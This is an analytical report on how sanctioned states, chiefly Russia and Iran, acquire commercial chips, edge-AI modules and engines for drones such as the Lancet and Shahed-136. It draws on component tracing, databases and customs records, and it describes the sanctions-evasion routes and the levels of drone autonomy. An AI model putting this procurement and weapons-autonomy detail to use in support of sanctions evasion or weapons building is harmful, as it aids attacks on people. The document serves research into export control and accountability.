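# How sanctioned middle powers obtain AI-enabled weapons through commercial components

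## Sanctions, commercial parts and what AI does in a drone

Russia, Iran and North Korea are among the most heavily sanctioned states, and all three use foreign microchips in their drones and missiles. The United Nations Security Council has kept sanctions on North Korea since 2006. Iran has been under changing restrictions for about twenty years. A coalition of 39 governments has restricted trade with Russia since it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Yet investigators who take apart wreckage in Ukraine keep finding recently made parts from American, European and Asian brands. One Shahed-136, an Iranian attack drone that came down in April 2023, contained a power converter that a Chinese company had made that January.

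That example comes from *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), a joint study by the export-control specialist David Hayes and Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones. In a sample of 3,211 parts from Russian weapons, CAR found that about two thirds of the drone parts were foreign and 7 percent were Russian, with the origin of the rest unknown. Russian missiles depended less on imports, since Russian firms had made about a third of their parts. CAR has found no evidence that North Korea makes its own microchips for its weapons.

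All three states are sanctioned middle powers, meaning that they have their own arms industries but cannot legally buy Western chips or make comparable ones in quantity. Many would call Russia a great power because of its nuclear arsenal and permanent seat on the Security Council, but its position in microelectronics and computing is weaker. Russia's AI strategy, updated in 2024, acknowledges limited access to advanced computing, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The strategy concentrates on applying algorithms and models that others have developed.

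### The parts of a strike drone

Two kinds of drone matter most here. A one-way attack drone flies a long distance, usually to coordinates its crew set before launch, and explodes there. A loitering munition flies over an area, looks for a target and destroys itself when it strikes. Both have much the same working parts.

A model-aircraft builder could buy almost everything needed for a drone's airframe and engine. Some of the cheapest Russian types are made of foam and plywood. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that forensic experts in Kyiv found Chinese engines, Japanese bearings and Polish fuel pumps in Russian-built Shaheds.

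The flight controller is a circuit board that keeps the drone level and on course. It reads accelerometers, gyroscopes and magnetometers, which measure movement and heading, and adjusts the control surfaces many times a second. Phones, cars and hobby drones use the same types of sensor. Hayes and CAR note that export-control regimes long treated such sensors, like small antennas, as low-risk goods, although the sensors are key components of the weapons used in Ukraine.

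Satellite navigation requires an antenna and a receiver, which is an ordinary product. The antenna may be closer to a purpose-built military item, because Russia fits many weapons with antenna arrays whose main chip works out which incoming signals to ignore. These arrays also contain commercial electronics.

A drone needs an optical or thermal camera if it must find something, but not if it only flies to fixed coordinates. The radio sends video and receives commands, and it can be as simple as a mobile-phone modem. In November 2026, UNN's *Европейские компоненты в российском оружии* (2026) relayed journalists' finding that Russian drones had carried Tele2 and Telia SIM cards activated in Lithuania in 2024.

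The remaining component is the on-board computer. A simple processor is enough for a drone that flies to coordinates, but one that interprets camera images needs an edge module, a small computer that runs AI models without a link to a data centre. The main example is Nvidia's Jetson, a product for robots and other machines with cameras. Bondar lists Jetson modules among the parts recovered from three types of Russian drone.

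The explosive charge may be the only plainly military part of the drone, and crews often fit it just before use. A supplier of motors or circuit boards is therefore unlikely to know what the finished product will be.

To estimate where the AI-related hardware in Russian drones comes from, Bondar took the parts that Ukrainian military intelligence had listed from the drones and kept those that could support AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. Companies with headquarters in the United States accounted for about 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory and 38 percent of the sensors. Chinese companies supplied less than 9 percent of the total. The count includes every processor that could in theory run AI, though many probably did something simpler. The shares are based on where companies have their headquarters, and chips are often made in a different country.

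### Four jobs for on-board AI

Most AI on a drone is machine vision, software that recognises objects or terrain in camera images. It can do four separate jobs, which news reports tend to lump together as "autonomous". All four are in demand because of radio jamming, in which a transmitter drowns a signal in noise. Satellite-navigation signals are so faint by the time they reach the ground that a modest transmitter can swamp them. The link between a drone and its operator is stronger, but it weakens with distance and often breaks when the drone drops behind a hill or building, which tends to happen just before impact.

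**Visual navigation** means finding a drone's position by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the ground. A drone that has lost satellite signals can still estimate its position from its accelerometers and gyroscopes, but small errors add up and the estimate drifts. If the software can match a road junction or river bend below with the same feature on a stored map, it can measure and correct the drift. The method works poorly over open water, fresh snow or anything else without landmarks. It does not involve choosing a target, and the drone may still be flying to a point that a person entered before launch.

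**Target lock** keeps a drone on a target that a person has chosen, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The operator watches the video and marks an object. In each new image, the software finds the patch that most resembles the marked one, measures how far it is from where it should be, and turns the drone to close the gap. This is a form of terminal guidance, which steers a weapon on to its target in the last part of the flight. If the link fails, the attack continues and nobody can call it off. The software does not need to identify the object. Bondar writes that on Russia's cheap, mass-produced Molniya, it follows contrast and motion and does not classify anything. Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable instead, but the cable adds weight and reduces payload and endurance.

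**Recognising classes of object** requires a neural network trained on labelled pictures. The network draws boxes around the objects it detects in a new image and gives each one a label, such as "truck", and a score for how well the object fits that label. The technique has many civilian uses. For example, the Russian manufacturer ZALA Aero sells drones whose on-board software flags faults on energy infrastructure, fires and the edges of floods. Running the network on the drone is useful where there is jamming, because a drone that relies on a remote server to interpret its video cannot recognise objects when the connection drops. A drone that recognises objects itself can also send a short alert with coordinates, which is much easier to transmit over a poor link than continuous video. A person can still decide how to respond.

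**Autonomous target selection** means that the machine, not a person, chooses which object to strike. It takes little engineering beyond object recognition. The developer adds a rule that makes the drone attack a detected object that meets set conditions, instead of reporting it. Such a drone needs no radio link over the target area, so a jammer has no link to break.

Weapons selected their own targets long before modern machine vision. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that the Israeli Harpy, the main loitering munition in service until about 2015, finds and attacks radars whose exact positions were unknown before launch. A working radar emits a signal that few civilian objects resemble, but a parked truck emits no such signal, so software that selects trucks by camera has to tell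 military from civilian ones by appearance alone.

It is hard to tell from wreckage which of the four jobs an edge module did, because the same module can do all four and the software that determines its job often does not survive. Bondar says the parts in her own data show that the foundations for AI were there but do not confirm that the weapon acted autonomously. Investigators have to look for other clues, such as a missing radio, recovered code or film of the final approach.

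The usual phrase in official descriptions is "human in the loop", which Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue has become nearly meaningless. It once implied hands-on remote control, but now also covers a person who presses a button with little insight into what the system is doing or why. For the four jobs, it is more useful to ask who picked the object and whether anyone could still have stopped the attack.

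### Training on the ground, running in the air

Training a model takes far more computation than running it. In training, a computer runs a neural network on a large set of labelled images and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs match the labels. Running the model, called inference, means passing one new image through the network while the parameters stay fixed.

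A small, freely available detector typically has about 7 million parameters and needs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per image. At 30 images a second, that is about 480 billion operations per second. The parameters fill 14 megabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia rates even the smaller modules of its Jetson Orin range at tens of trillions of simple operations per second, so they have spare capacity, although real software uses only part of the rated speed.

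Training the same detector might involve showing it 100,000 images 300 times each. Each showing would take about three times as much computation as running the detector on one image, because training also calculates corrections to the detector. The total would be 100,000 × 300 × 3, or 90 million times the computation needed to run it on one image. One server-grade graphics processor can finish this in days. The developers can do the training on the ground in any country, then copy the trained detector on to as many drones as they like.

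Some of the training has to be repeated because vehicles, camouflage and seasons change, and a detector trained on summer pictures may do badly in snow. Bondar reports that the Russian drone maker Kronshtadt markets a system called Mushtra-E for this purpose. It collects imagery from the user's drones, checks it, retrains the network and loads the new version onto the drones. The heavy computing stays at an air base or headquarters, or in a field unit.

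A drone's onboard computer must be small and light, use little electric power and respond quickly. Graphics processors suit the task because they carry out many calculations at once, and a few milliseconds can matter in the last seconds of a dive. They also need separate memory chips to hold the AI model's parameters and the incoming images, which is why Bondar counts memory as AI hardware.

US export rules decide which AI chips need a licence largely by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's speed, and they aim mainly at data-centre chips. Simmons-Edler and colleagues concluded in 2024 that restrictions on AI hardware would be futile against the spread of autonomous weapons. Drones need little computing power, which supports their conclusion. Their argument does not settle whether restrictions can still make such weapons more expensive, slower to build or less reliable.

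### Sanctions, control lists and end-use controls

Governments try to stop the trade with three legal tools. Sanctions prohibit dealings with particular people, firms or countries, whatever the goods. A control list names goods that no one may export without a licence, and most national lists draw on four international arrangements, among them the Missile Technology Control Regime. An end-use control, or catch-all control, requires a licence for an item, even an unlisted one, when the exporter knows or is told of a forbidden use. Most ordinary electronics are not on control lists. Many of the American parts in the wreckage fall into a class that US rules call EAR99, which a firm may export without a licence unless the destination, the buyer or the use is forbidden. Stopping a sale then depends on what the exporter knows, and a distributor's customer rarely discloses that he supplies a drone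 factory. Diversion, the passing of goods from a lawful buyer to a forbidden user or use, relies on this lack of knowledge. To warn exporters, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US have agreed on a Common High Priority List (CHPL) of goods at high risk of diversion to Russian weapons.

### How investigators know

Evidence about foreign parts comes mainly from CAR's field teams, from a database that Ukrainian military intelligence runs, and from customs records.

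CAR has worked with the national authorities in Ukraine since 2018. Its teams photograph weapons and parts where they find them or where the authorities hold them, and record every marking. They then begin component tracing, which uses a recovered part's markings to follow it from the maker through each later owner. They ask the manufacturer who bought that batch, then ask the buyer where it went next, and so on. Between February 2022 and April 2025, CAR sent more than 1,500 such requests. Investigations into hundreds of supply chains, for parts from many different makers, led back to a handful of large distributors. CAR found no evidence that any manufacturer had exported such parts directly to Iran or North Korea, or to Russia after the invasion.

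A chip's production date is particularly useful because a weapon cannot be older than its newest part. A chip made in 2024 therefore proves that the supply line was open in 2024. A chip made in 2020 is much weaker evidence, because it may have been in a Russian warehouse since before the invasion.

Hayes and CAR say that the teams reach only part of the material Ukraine recovers, that its condition varies greatly, and that the same part is not always available to compare across two weapons. The sample, though large at well over 12,000 documented components, is therefore uneven. CAR has confirmed with the companies whose brands appear on the parts that some are counterfeit. Sales practices in the industry also make tracing harder. The European maker of a relay from a North Korean missile told CAR that it mass-produces such parts without serial numbers, sells through many distributors and cannot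 see onward sales. Outsiders cannot repeat all of the work because CAR's method includes withholding some markings from publication. CAR also depends on Ukrainian authorities for access, though it reaches its own conclusions. According to UNN, CAR has a rule against commenting on the work of national agencies, so its silence about a Ukrainian finding does not indicate agreement or disagreement.

Ukraine's anti-corruption agency opened the country's database of foreign weapon components in December 2023 with more than 2,000 entries (NACP, 2023). Military intelligence now runs it on the portal War & Sanctions, and experts from Ukrainian research institutions identify the parts, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine intelligence adds 100+ foreign weapon components to database* (2025). By 30 September 2026, War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons* listed 6,107 components from 208 weapons.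 An entry gives the component's marking, the weapon, the manufacturer, the country of its headquarters and sometimes a production date. Some entries name no manufacturer because nobody has identified one.

Ukraine is a party to the war and openly wants foreign governments to cut off these supplies. The portal's database page also lists measures that governments and companies should take. Its operators therefore have a motive to draw attention to Western parts, which Western governments can do something about. The entries can still be accurate, and a manufacturer can check a marking against its own records. NV's *Novel Russian jet-powered drones rely on Chinese, Taiwanese, U.S. components* (2026) reported that Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said in September 2026 that Ukraine was recording every part from the new jet-powered Shaheds with its serial number, which makes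 such checks easier. CAR's separate sample supports the general picture, with US brands on a third of the parts from Russian missiles and drones, but it does not confirm every claim about a particular weapon or computer.

The database covers only foreign parts, so it cannot show what share of a weapon is foreign. Bondar's percentages are shares of the foreign parts that Ukraine has listed. Her figures rely on the database, so they do not independently confirm it.

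The share of American parts varies widely between small samples. In April 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described one jam-resistant antenna in which American companies had made only two of 15 components and Chinese companies most of the rest, according to dev.ua (2025). In October 2026 the same agency published a list for Russia's Kometa navigation system in which 28 of 37 foreign parts were American, as Militarnyi's *28 out of 37 Parts Made in USA* (2026) reported. Neither result is enough to establish a trend in the use of American chips.

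Customs records track goods before they are built into weapons. Russia has stopped publishing its overall customs figures, and records of individual shipments are available only through unofficial channels, according to the KSE Institute (2026), a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics. The institute therefore uses Chinese customs data and the exports that Russia's trading partners report to the UN. It finds that China accounts for about 75 percent of reported exports of high-priority goods to Russia. This figure leaves out goods that smugglers declare as something else or send through a country that reports nothing.

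Shipment records can be much more specific. In December 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle used customs records to show that at least $108 million of Nvidia products had reached Russia since the invasion, as reported in TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026). But Nvidia sells gaming cards and data-centre processors as well as Jetson modules, so a customs total does not separate a computer for a drone from one for a design office or home gaming. Tying a shipment to a weapon requires a marked part from a wreck that the manufacturer can match to a particular consignment.

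## The Lancet: a Russian loitering munition with an Nvidia computer

The Lancet is an early and well-documented case of a Russian weapon with an Nvidia computer on board. ZALA Aero, a drone maker in the Kalashnikov group, unveiled it in 2019, and Russian forces tried it in Syria before they began using it in Ukraine in 2022. In March 2023 the Ukrainian military showed the inside of a captured Lancet, which contained a Jetson TX2, an edge-computing module that Nvidia launched in 2017. Later Russian weapons, such as the V2U and Molniya drones, carry the much faster Jetson Orin, according to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026). The Lancet still matters because some analysts and reporters took the module as a sign of working AI, though there was much less evidence of working AI than of the module itself.

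The Lancet-3, the main early version, has two X-shaped sets of wings, a composite body and an electric motor. A crew of two unfolds it and launches it from a catapult. ZALA advertises a range of about 40 km and a speed of 80 to 110 km/h, and the drone carries up to 3 kg of explosive. Russian units usually launch it after a reconnaissance drone has found a target, typically a gun, tank or air-defence system some way behind the front.

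### The parts inside

*Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, Faragasso's report for the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research organisation, collects the public information on the drone's components up to December 2023. He worked from photographs and documents that the Ukrainian military and private individuals had put online, and did not take a Lancet apart himself. For the Jetson he relied on the Ukrainian teardown of March 2023, so the report does not independently confirm that finding.

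The motor was an AXI 5330, which the Czech firm Model Motors sells to builders of model aircraft. In some photographs, tape covers the logo. The satellite-navigation receiver, from the Swiss company u-blox, could use American, European, Russian and Chinese satellites and had some built-in resistance to jamming. Faragasso found no separate anti-jamming unit like the one in the Shahed-136.

The Lancet had a second capable processor, a Zynq chip from Xilinx, an American company that AMD now owns. The chip combines an ordinary processor with circuits that a designer can reconfigure after manufacture. *Foreign Components in Russian Military Drones* (Bilousova, Zagrebelska et al., 2023), a KSE Institute study, suggested that a processor of this type could handle a drone's video, including object detection and tracking. Some or all of the image processing may therefore have run on the Zynq rather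 than the Jetson. The study covered 174 foreign parts from the Lancet, two Shahed models and the Orlan-10 reconnaissance drone, and attributed 69 percent of them to American-owned companies. One of its four authors, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, is now Ukraine's sanctions commissioner.

Faragasso could trace only the power source, lithium-polymer batteries branded AccumStation, to a Russian maker. ZALA says it makes the airframe and the camera. However, Ukraine's anti-corruption agency counted the battery among the imported parts and described the camera as foreign-made (NACP, 2024). War & Sanctions, Ukraine's database of foreign components, also lists AccumStation as a manufacturer, but it lists the Russian chip designer Baikal Electronics too, so the listing does not prove that AccumStation is foreign. A Russian firm may have assembled the packs from imported cells, in which case both accounts of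 the battery would be partly right.

### What the computer could do for an operator

According to Faragasso, Russian designers can program the module to spot likely targets, pass the information to the operator and help the drone strike accurately. An attack with an operator in control might work as follows. A reconnaissance drone finds a howitzer and reports its coordinates. The crew launches a Lancet, which flies towards them by satellite navigation and sends back video from its nose camera. Software on the Jetson draws boxes around vehicles, which helps the operator search a small, unsteady image. The operator picks the howitzer and orders the attack, and a target lock then keeps the drone on it.

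A TX2 could do this with little computing capacity to spare. Nvidia rated it at about 1.3 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that such software often uses. A small detector processing 30 images a second would use more than a third of that in theory, and probably most of it in practice. Following an object that the operator has already marked takes far less computation.

Such a target lock is more useful against moving targets. A Lancet dives at up to 300 km/h, or about 83 metres per second. If jamming cuts the radio link 250 metres from the target, a drone at that speed has three seconds left to fly. In that time a truck at 36 km/h moves 30 metres, so a drone that held its course would miss it. The same drone would have a fair chance of hitting a parked howitzer without tracking software.

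War & Sanctions' *UAV "Lancet"* (2024) lists a microcontroller from the Dutch company NXP in the radio that carries the operator's commands and the drone's telemetry. According to NACP, the drone can stay in the air and track a target, then attack quickly once the operator gives the command.

The evidence that the Lancet detonates automatically near its target is stronger than the evidence for its AI functions. Ukrainian crews put wire cages around their guns, which often disrupt the impact fuses on drones. Faragasso reported that the Lancet defeats the cages by using a rangefinder to explode at a set distance from the target. This doesn't require machine vision. Ukrainian military intelligence has since listed a Swiss-brand microcontroller in a War & Sanctions entry for the Lancet's combined rangefinder and warhead control unit. War & Sanctions' *UAV "Lancet-3", Tail Number 56. 024Z111 525*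 (2024) also lists a Texas Instruments chip from that drone's rangefinder.

### The evidence for autonomy

Faragasso makes stronger claims about the Lancet's AI in the report's key findings than in its main text. According to the key findings, the Jetson allows the Lancet to "autonomously seek and track specific objects alone or in groups". In the main text, the AI capability is "purported", and the drone "reportedly" identifies and attacks targets in groups. The source for the group attacks was a *Forbes* article of July 2023 about a new "swarming" version.

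That version was probably the Izdeliye-53 ("Product 53"), which flies from a four-tube launcher. Reports at the time described drones that would share information about armoured vehicles and choose targets from preset categories, which would be autonomous target selection. The Russian government said it had used the Izdeliye-53 in combat, but Faragasso noted that no evidence of this had emerged. People thus seem to have first made the strongest claim of autonomy about a version that nobody had shown in action, and later applied it to the ordinary Lancet-3. Similarly, the headline of Asia Times' *Russia's killer Lancet drone runs on American AI* (May 2024) presents the AI as fact, while the article calls it "alleged".

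Bilousova and colleagues wrote that the later Lancet-3M can fly under operator control, autonomous control or a mixture of the two, but they did not explain what they meant by "autonomous". In their description of the Orlan-10's autonomous mode, the drone follows a preset route by satellite navigation and records what it sees. If they meant the same for the Lancet, "autonomous" does not refer to choosing targets.

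ZALA's advertising is also ambiguous. The company promoted a television guidance unit, which lets a person control the drone in the last part of its flight. But its chief designer, Aleksandr Zakharov, also spoke of "air mining", in which a Lancet dives at full speed on a flying enemy drone. Such an interception would be very hard to steer by hand over a video link, so the idea implies automatic tracking. However, this was a sales claim and does not show that a Lancet ever intercepted a drone this way.

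Videos of real strikes do little to show whether the Lancet's target lock works. Russian channels published many videos of Lancets hitting Western-made tanks and other vehicles, some of them from the drones' own cameras. Ozsváth, in a Hungarian journal article on the Lancet, pointed to their enormous propaganda value for the Russian government. The Lancet destroys itself, so film from its own camera survives only if the drone transmitted it. In those attacks the video link was still working close to impact, and an operator could have been steering. A target lock would matter most when the link is broken, but those attacks leave no film of the final approach unless another drone recorded it.

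The videos also give a poor idea of how often the weapon works. LostArmour, a pro-Russian website that catalogues strikes, had counted 1,163 Lancet attacks by the end of February 2024 and classed only 92 of them, about 8 percent, as misses. Nearly half of the attacks were against artillery, which is usually stationary when it fires. *Russian Sparta Unit Used 100 Lancet UAVs, Hitting Only Three Targets* (Safronov, 2026) reports that Pavel Gubarev, a pro-Russian militant, later said the Sparta unit had launched about 100 Lancets in three months and hit only a self-propelled gun, a dugout and a kiosk. He said Ukrainian air defence had stopped most of the rest, and Russian troops had destroyed some by mistake.

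Gubarev was attacking the unit's commander and had reason to make the result look bad, though he found no fault with the crews or the technology. Still, Russian publicity rarely includes drones that Ukrainian forces shoot down on the way, which would account for much of the difference. Neither set of figures shows whether a person or a program was steering in the last seconds.

The best evidence that the Lancet does not routinely operate autonomously came from Ukraine's military intelligence agency in March 2026, three years after the Ukrainian military had displayed the TX2. Hubina (2026) reports in *Ukrainian intelligence agency reveals inner components of Russian Lancet and Scalpel drones* that, according to the agency, an operator guides the Lancet in real time and Russia is "attempting to introduce" elements of autonomous guidance with Jetson-based modules. This cautious description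 is more credible because the agency would have gained from a more alarming one.

The statement does not exclude a target lock, which an operator can use while guiding a drone in real time. It is mainly evidence against Lancets regularly choosing what to strike. The English wording of the release is also uncertain. Hubina wrote of "autonomous guidance", whereas ArmyInform's *Ukraine’s Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026) used "autonomous targeting". "Guidance" could mean only steering on to a target that a person has picked, while "targeting" suggests that the machine picks the target.

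Code from a working module would do much to settle the matter. Militarnyi reported that Ukrainian specialists obtained such evidence for a Molniya drone in 2026, when they read the images and software on an unencrypted Jetson. The evidence for the Lancet still consists of the presence of the hardware and what people have said about it.

### When the parts were bought

The TX2 had been on sale for about five years when the United States and its allies imposed broad export controls on Russia in February 2022. Western governments had restricted sales to the Russian military since 2014, but a Russian civilian company could buy such a module as ordinary robotics equipment. The module in the March 2023 Lancet may well have come from stock bought before the 2022 controls, but without a production date, a later purchase is also possible.

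The newer weapons offer firmer evidence. The Nvidia chip in the S-71M missile, for example, must have reached Russia after the controls took effect. Nvidia stopped direct sales to Russia in 2022, and OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* noted that this Jetson model went on sale a year later. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* reported that markings date the processor's packaging to October 2025.

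The signs of later purchases for the Lancet are indirect. One is the number of Lancets used. If every Lancet carried a Jetson, which nobody has established, the attacks on LostArmour's list alone would have used more than 1,100 modules by February 2024, and ZALA would have needed a large pre-war stock to supply them.

UNN's *Chessmen are being assembled* reported that the Russian company IDS Solution, which has ties to a Lancet manufacturer, bought Nvidia products through Mvizion, an intermediary in Uzbekistan. These purchases probably followed the invasion, since a buyer has little reason to use an Uzbek intermediary while direct sales are open, but they could have involved Nvidia products other than the Jetson. Kun.uz's *US Department of Commerce imposes sanctions against Mvizion company from Uzbekistan* (2023) reported that the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Mvizion and ZALA's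 parent company, Aeroscan, in November 2023. By then, Lancets had been striking targets in Ukraine for more than a year.

More is known about how the motor reached Russia. The Czech company Model Motors said that it had ended sales to Russia in 2022 and that a third party had probably supplied the motor in the Lancet. Bilousova and colleagues found only one company, Legion Komplekt, that had imported the brand's motors into Russia since the invasion, possibly through Lithuania. They did not show that these motors went to ZALA, the Lancet's maker. They also found that OMP, one of ZALA's main suppliers, had imported motors from three Chinese companies, so ZALA may have been able to continue production without Czech motors.

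### The Lancet in 2026

Ukrainian military intelligence published the most recent detailed account of the drone's electronics in March 2026. It covered the Lancet and the Scalpel, a lesser-known Russian drone of similar shape, and identified 62 electronic components in the two. Most were foreign, chiefly from the United States, with others from Switzerland and China. The summary did not mention the Czech Republic, but the count excluded motors, so it does not show that ZALA has changed its motor supplier.

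The agency did not specify which Jetson model the Lancet now uses. It compared the technology with that of the V2U, which has an Orin, so the Lancet probably has a newer module than the TX2. That module would be many times faster, with the operator still in control of the attack.

The drone may also fly farther than the usual estimate of its maximum range, about 50 km. Ukrainian forces shot down an aircraft over Kyiv on 16 March 2026, and military intelligence identified the remains as a Lancet. Kyiv is much more than 50 km from any Russian-held territory. The agency thought Russia might have upgraded the weapon, but a larger drone could also have carried it most of the way. In either case, the normal radio link would not reach that far, so the crew would have needed a relay, a mobile network or more automation on board. Which of these they used cannot be determined from the wreck alone.

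Gubarev estimates that a Lancet now costs 3 to 5.5 million roubles (about $37,000 to $67,000). Rosoboronexport, the Russian state arms exporter, said in 2023 that it was not selling the drone abroad because Russian forces needed so many. Russia cleared the Lancet for export in February 2026. Iran had already claimed in April 2024 to have built a similar drone.

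## The Shahed-136: a drone made of commercial parts in Iran and Russia

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian one-way attack drone with a reported range of up to 2,000 km. The basic version has no camera and can only hit fixed targets, such as a power station or a refinery, whereas a Lancet crew uses the drone's camera to look for a gun or a tank. The Houthi movement in Yemen has used the Shahed-136 against merchant ships in the Red Sea. Russia builds its own version, the Geran-2, and the United States and China have made similar drones.

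*From Shahed to Geran* (Bondar and Errera, 2026) describes the version that Ukrainian forces first recovered in September 2022. It was 3.5 metres long, with a wingspan of 2.5 metres and a body of fibreglass, carbon fibre and a light honeycomb material. It carried a warhead of about 54 kg, and a 50-horsepower piston engine drove its propeller. A satellite receiver called Nasir gave the drone its position, and inertial sensors in a navigation unit called Sadra kept it roughly on course when jamming blocked the satellite signals. The receiver and the navigation unit were Iranian designs that relied largely on foreign chips, and the engine was an Iranian copy of a German one.

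Iran developed the drone under a UN Security Council resolution that, from 2015 to October 2023, limited the transfer to Iran of goods on the Missile Technology Control Regime's list. The list includes drones that can fly 300 km or more, as the Shahed can. But the regime deals mainly with complete systems and specialised equipment, while most of the parts in a Shahed are ordinary electronics. When Conflict Armament Research (CAR) asked manufacturers and governments about parts from the wreckage in Ukraine, they often replied that the parts had not been under export control when they were sold.

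### What is inside a Shahed

CAR's teams examined 20 Shahed-136-type drones in Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 and recorded nearly 2,000 components. According to Hayes and CAR, more than 1,400 of these had markings that identified the maker. All but 15 of those came from companies headquartered in 13 countries other than Russia and Iran. Nine of the 15 were Russian and six were Iranian, including engines.

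Foreign parts therefore made up about 99 percent of those with a known maker, but this does not mean that 99 percent of the drone is foreign. Each part counts equally, whether it is a tiny voltage regulator or an engine. If an Iranian company designs a navigation unit and fits it with 50 foreign chips, the count rises by 50 foreign parts but leaves out the Iranian design work. The makers of the remaining parts, up to about 600, are unknown.

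The sample also mixes drones from Iranian and Russian factories, because CAR could not always tell which country had built each drone. It therefore cannot show whether Russia reduced the foreign share after it took over production. American brands were more common in Iranian weapons than in Russian ones, and 48 percent of the components from Iranian drones carried the marks of US-owned companies.

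### The Limbach engine

The Shahed-136's engine is a copy of the L550E, a small piston engine from the German company Limbach. The Wisconsin Project, an American organisation that studies weapons proliferation, traced how the design spread using company records, leaked US diplomatic cables and sanctions notices. According to its study *The Cat's Out of the Bag*, Iran probably obtained as many as 34 L550Es in 2005 and 2006 through front companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan. The intermediaries falsified the export papers and shipped the engines through third countries. US officials suspected that an Iranian state aircraft maker wanted them for drones.

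In 2010 Yousef Aboutalebi, an Iranian businessman with ties to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), claimed to have copied several Western drone engines. By March 2011 his company, Mado, was advertising a copy of the L550E engine as the MD550. In 2013 Syrian rebels shot down an Iranian reconnaissance drone that seemed to have an MD550.

Iran still took years to turn the engine into a mass-produced weapon. It displayed a delta-wing attack drone in December 2014, but the type then disappeared from public view until 2019. The Wisconsin Project suggests that a shortage of engines or other parts may explain the gap. Every attack drone destroys its engine, whereas a few dozen engines can keep a small fleet of reusable reconnaissance drones flying.

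Limbach's founding family sold the company in December 2011 to Shuide Chen, a businessman in Germany who came from Xiamen, China. In November 2012 another investor, Congming Chen, set up Xiamen Limbach to make and sell the engines in China, and in 2017 his holding company bought the German firm outright. By September 2013 a Beijing drone company was also advertising Mado's copies.

Mado may have made more engines than Iran needed and sold the surplus in China. But the US Treasury has published information suggesting that Iran also bought from China. A Hong Kong company belonging to Aboutalebi's Chinese business partner received hundreds of thousands of dollars from apparent front companies in Turkey. It also paid more than $450,000 to another Hong Kong company for aluminium castings and spark-plug caps, both of which are used in engines.

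The Wisconsin Project acknowledges that none of this proves that a Limbach company sold engines or parts to Iran, knowingly or not. It argues that Limbach's owners must have known that Iran had sought the engines before, probably knew that copies were on sale, and should have taken more care.

The evidence for sales to Russia is stronger. In the second half of 2023, the Russian arms company Kupol began making a Shahed derivative called the Garpiya with parts that came directly from China. It bought L550E engines from Xiamen Limbach through Chinese and Russian intermediaries. The United States sanctioned Xiamen Limbach in October 2024, and the EU followed in December. The EU also said it suspected the company of sharing the engine's design with firms that made Shahed engines. When the Wisconsin Project published its study, neither the United States nor the EU had sanctioned Congming Chen.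 His group had registered another Limbach company in Xi'an shortly before the American sanctions.

The engine was not advanced, and by 2024 companies in China, and perhaps in Iran, could make it without German help. Bondar and Errera report that Kupol used two Chinese copies interchangeably, in case it lost a supplier. Banning exports earlier or blocking the 2017 sale of Limbach might have delayed the Shahed, but a determined buyer could probably have found another piston engine of similar power.

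### How Iran bought the electronics

In 2023, CAR investigators found a Japanese-made electronic component in the wreckage of a Shahed-136 in Ukraine. It was the same model as a component that the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen had recorded in delta-wing drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. The manufacturer confirmed from its records that both came from one production batch, which it had shipped to a company in Hong Kong in 2017. The paperwork listed an electronics firm in China as the end user. The Hong Kong company was not under sanctions at the time, but several governments have since sanctioned it.

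The match is good evidence that the drones used in both wars contained parts from the same supply line, because a manufacturer's own records link the parts. The 2019 attacks also show that some of the batch had reached Iran or its partners within two years. The part in Ukraine may have arrived at the same time and then spent several years in a warehouse.

Other parts moved much faster. The shortest interval Hayes and CAR give for a Shahed is a little over three months, between the manufacture of the Chinese power converter in January 2023 and the recovery of the drone containing it on 22 April. In that time the part had to pass through a seller, reach the factory, be built into the unit that measures the drone's airspeed and height, and travel to the front. Iran was therefore still buying new electronics in 2023.

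Ukraine has made a similar claim about Russian production in 2026. Its sanctions commissioner, Vlasiuk, said in Washington that Shaheds used in late March 2026 contained American parts made in late 2025, according to Militarnyi's *US Components Found in Shahed Drones Within Months of Production*. He said some of the parts were counterfeit but most were genuine. Vlasiuk was there to press for stricter controls, and CAR's sample of 20 drones cannot confirm his claim because it ends in 2024. The speed is plausible, however, since CAR had already measured a similar interval.

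Tracing parts may become harder. In October 2026 a representative of Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russian factories were destroying the markings on foreign electronics on a large scale during assembly (Militarnyi, *New MOKH Module for Autonomous Navigation Appears in Geran Drones*, 2026). If so, a repeat of CAR's study would identify fewer makers, even if the share of foreign parts had not changed.

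Iran's buyers have used many small intermediaries besides the ones in Hong Kong. *Iran's Drone Program*, a report by the commercial intelligence firm Strider, gives several examples. UN investigators found that an Indian food trading company had supplied Iran with Swedish components, which Iran built into drones that struck Saudi oil facilities in 2019. Investigators traced a South Korean servomotor, which moves a drone's control surfaces, from a Houthi drone to a Tehran toy shop that sold remote-controlled aircraft.

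Strider itself found that Pars Aero, an Iranian company that has supplied reconnaissance drones to the Iranian army, was a dealer for Foxtech, a Hong Kong drone seller. A 2020 Foxtech letter gave Pars Aero's address in the Iranian city of Kerman. Foxtech says it does not sell drones to Iran. As of 12 March 2026, neither company was on a US or allied sanctions list. The letter shows that Foxtech knew it was dealing with an Iranian company, but Strider, which sells supply-chain checks, does not show that Foxtech's goods ended up in a Shahed.

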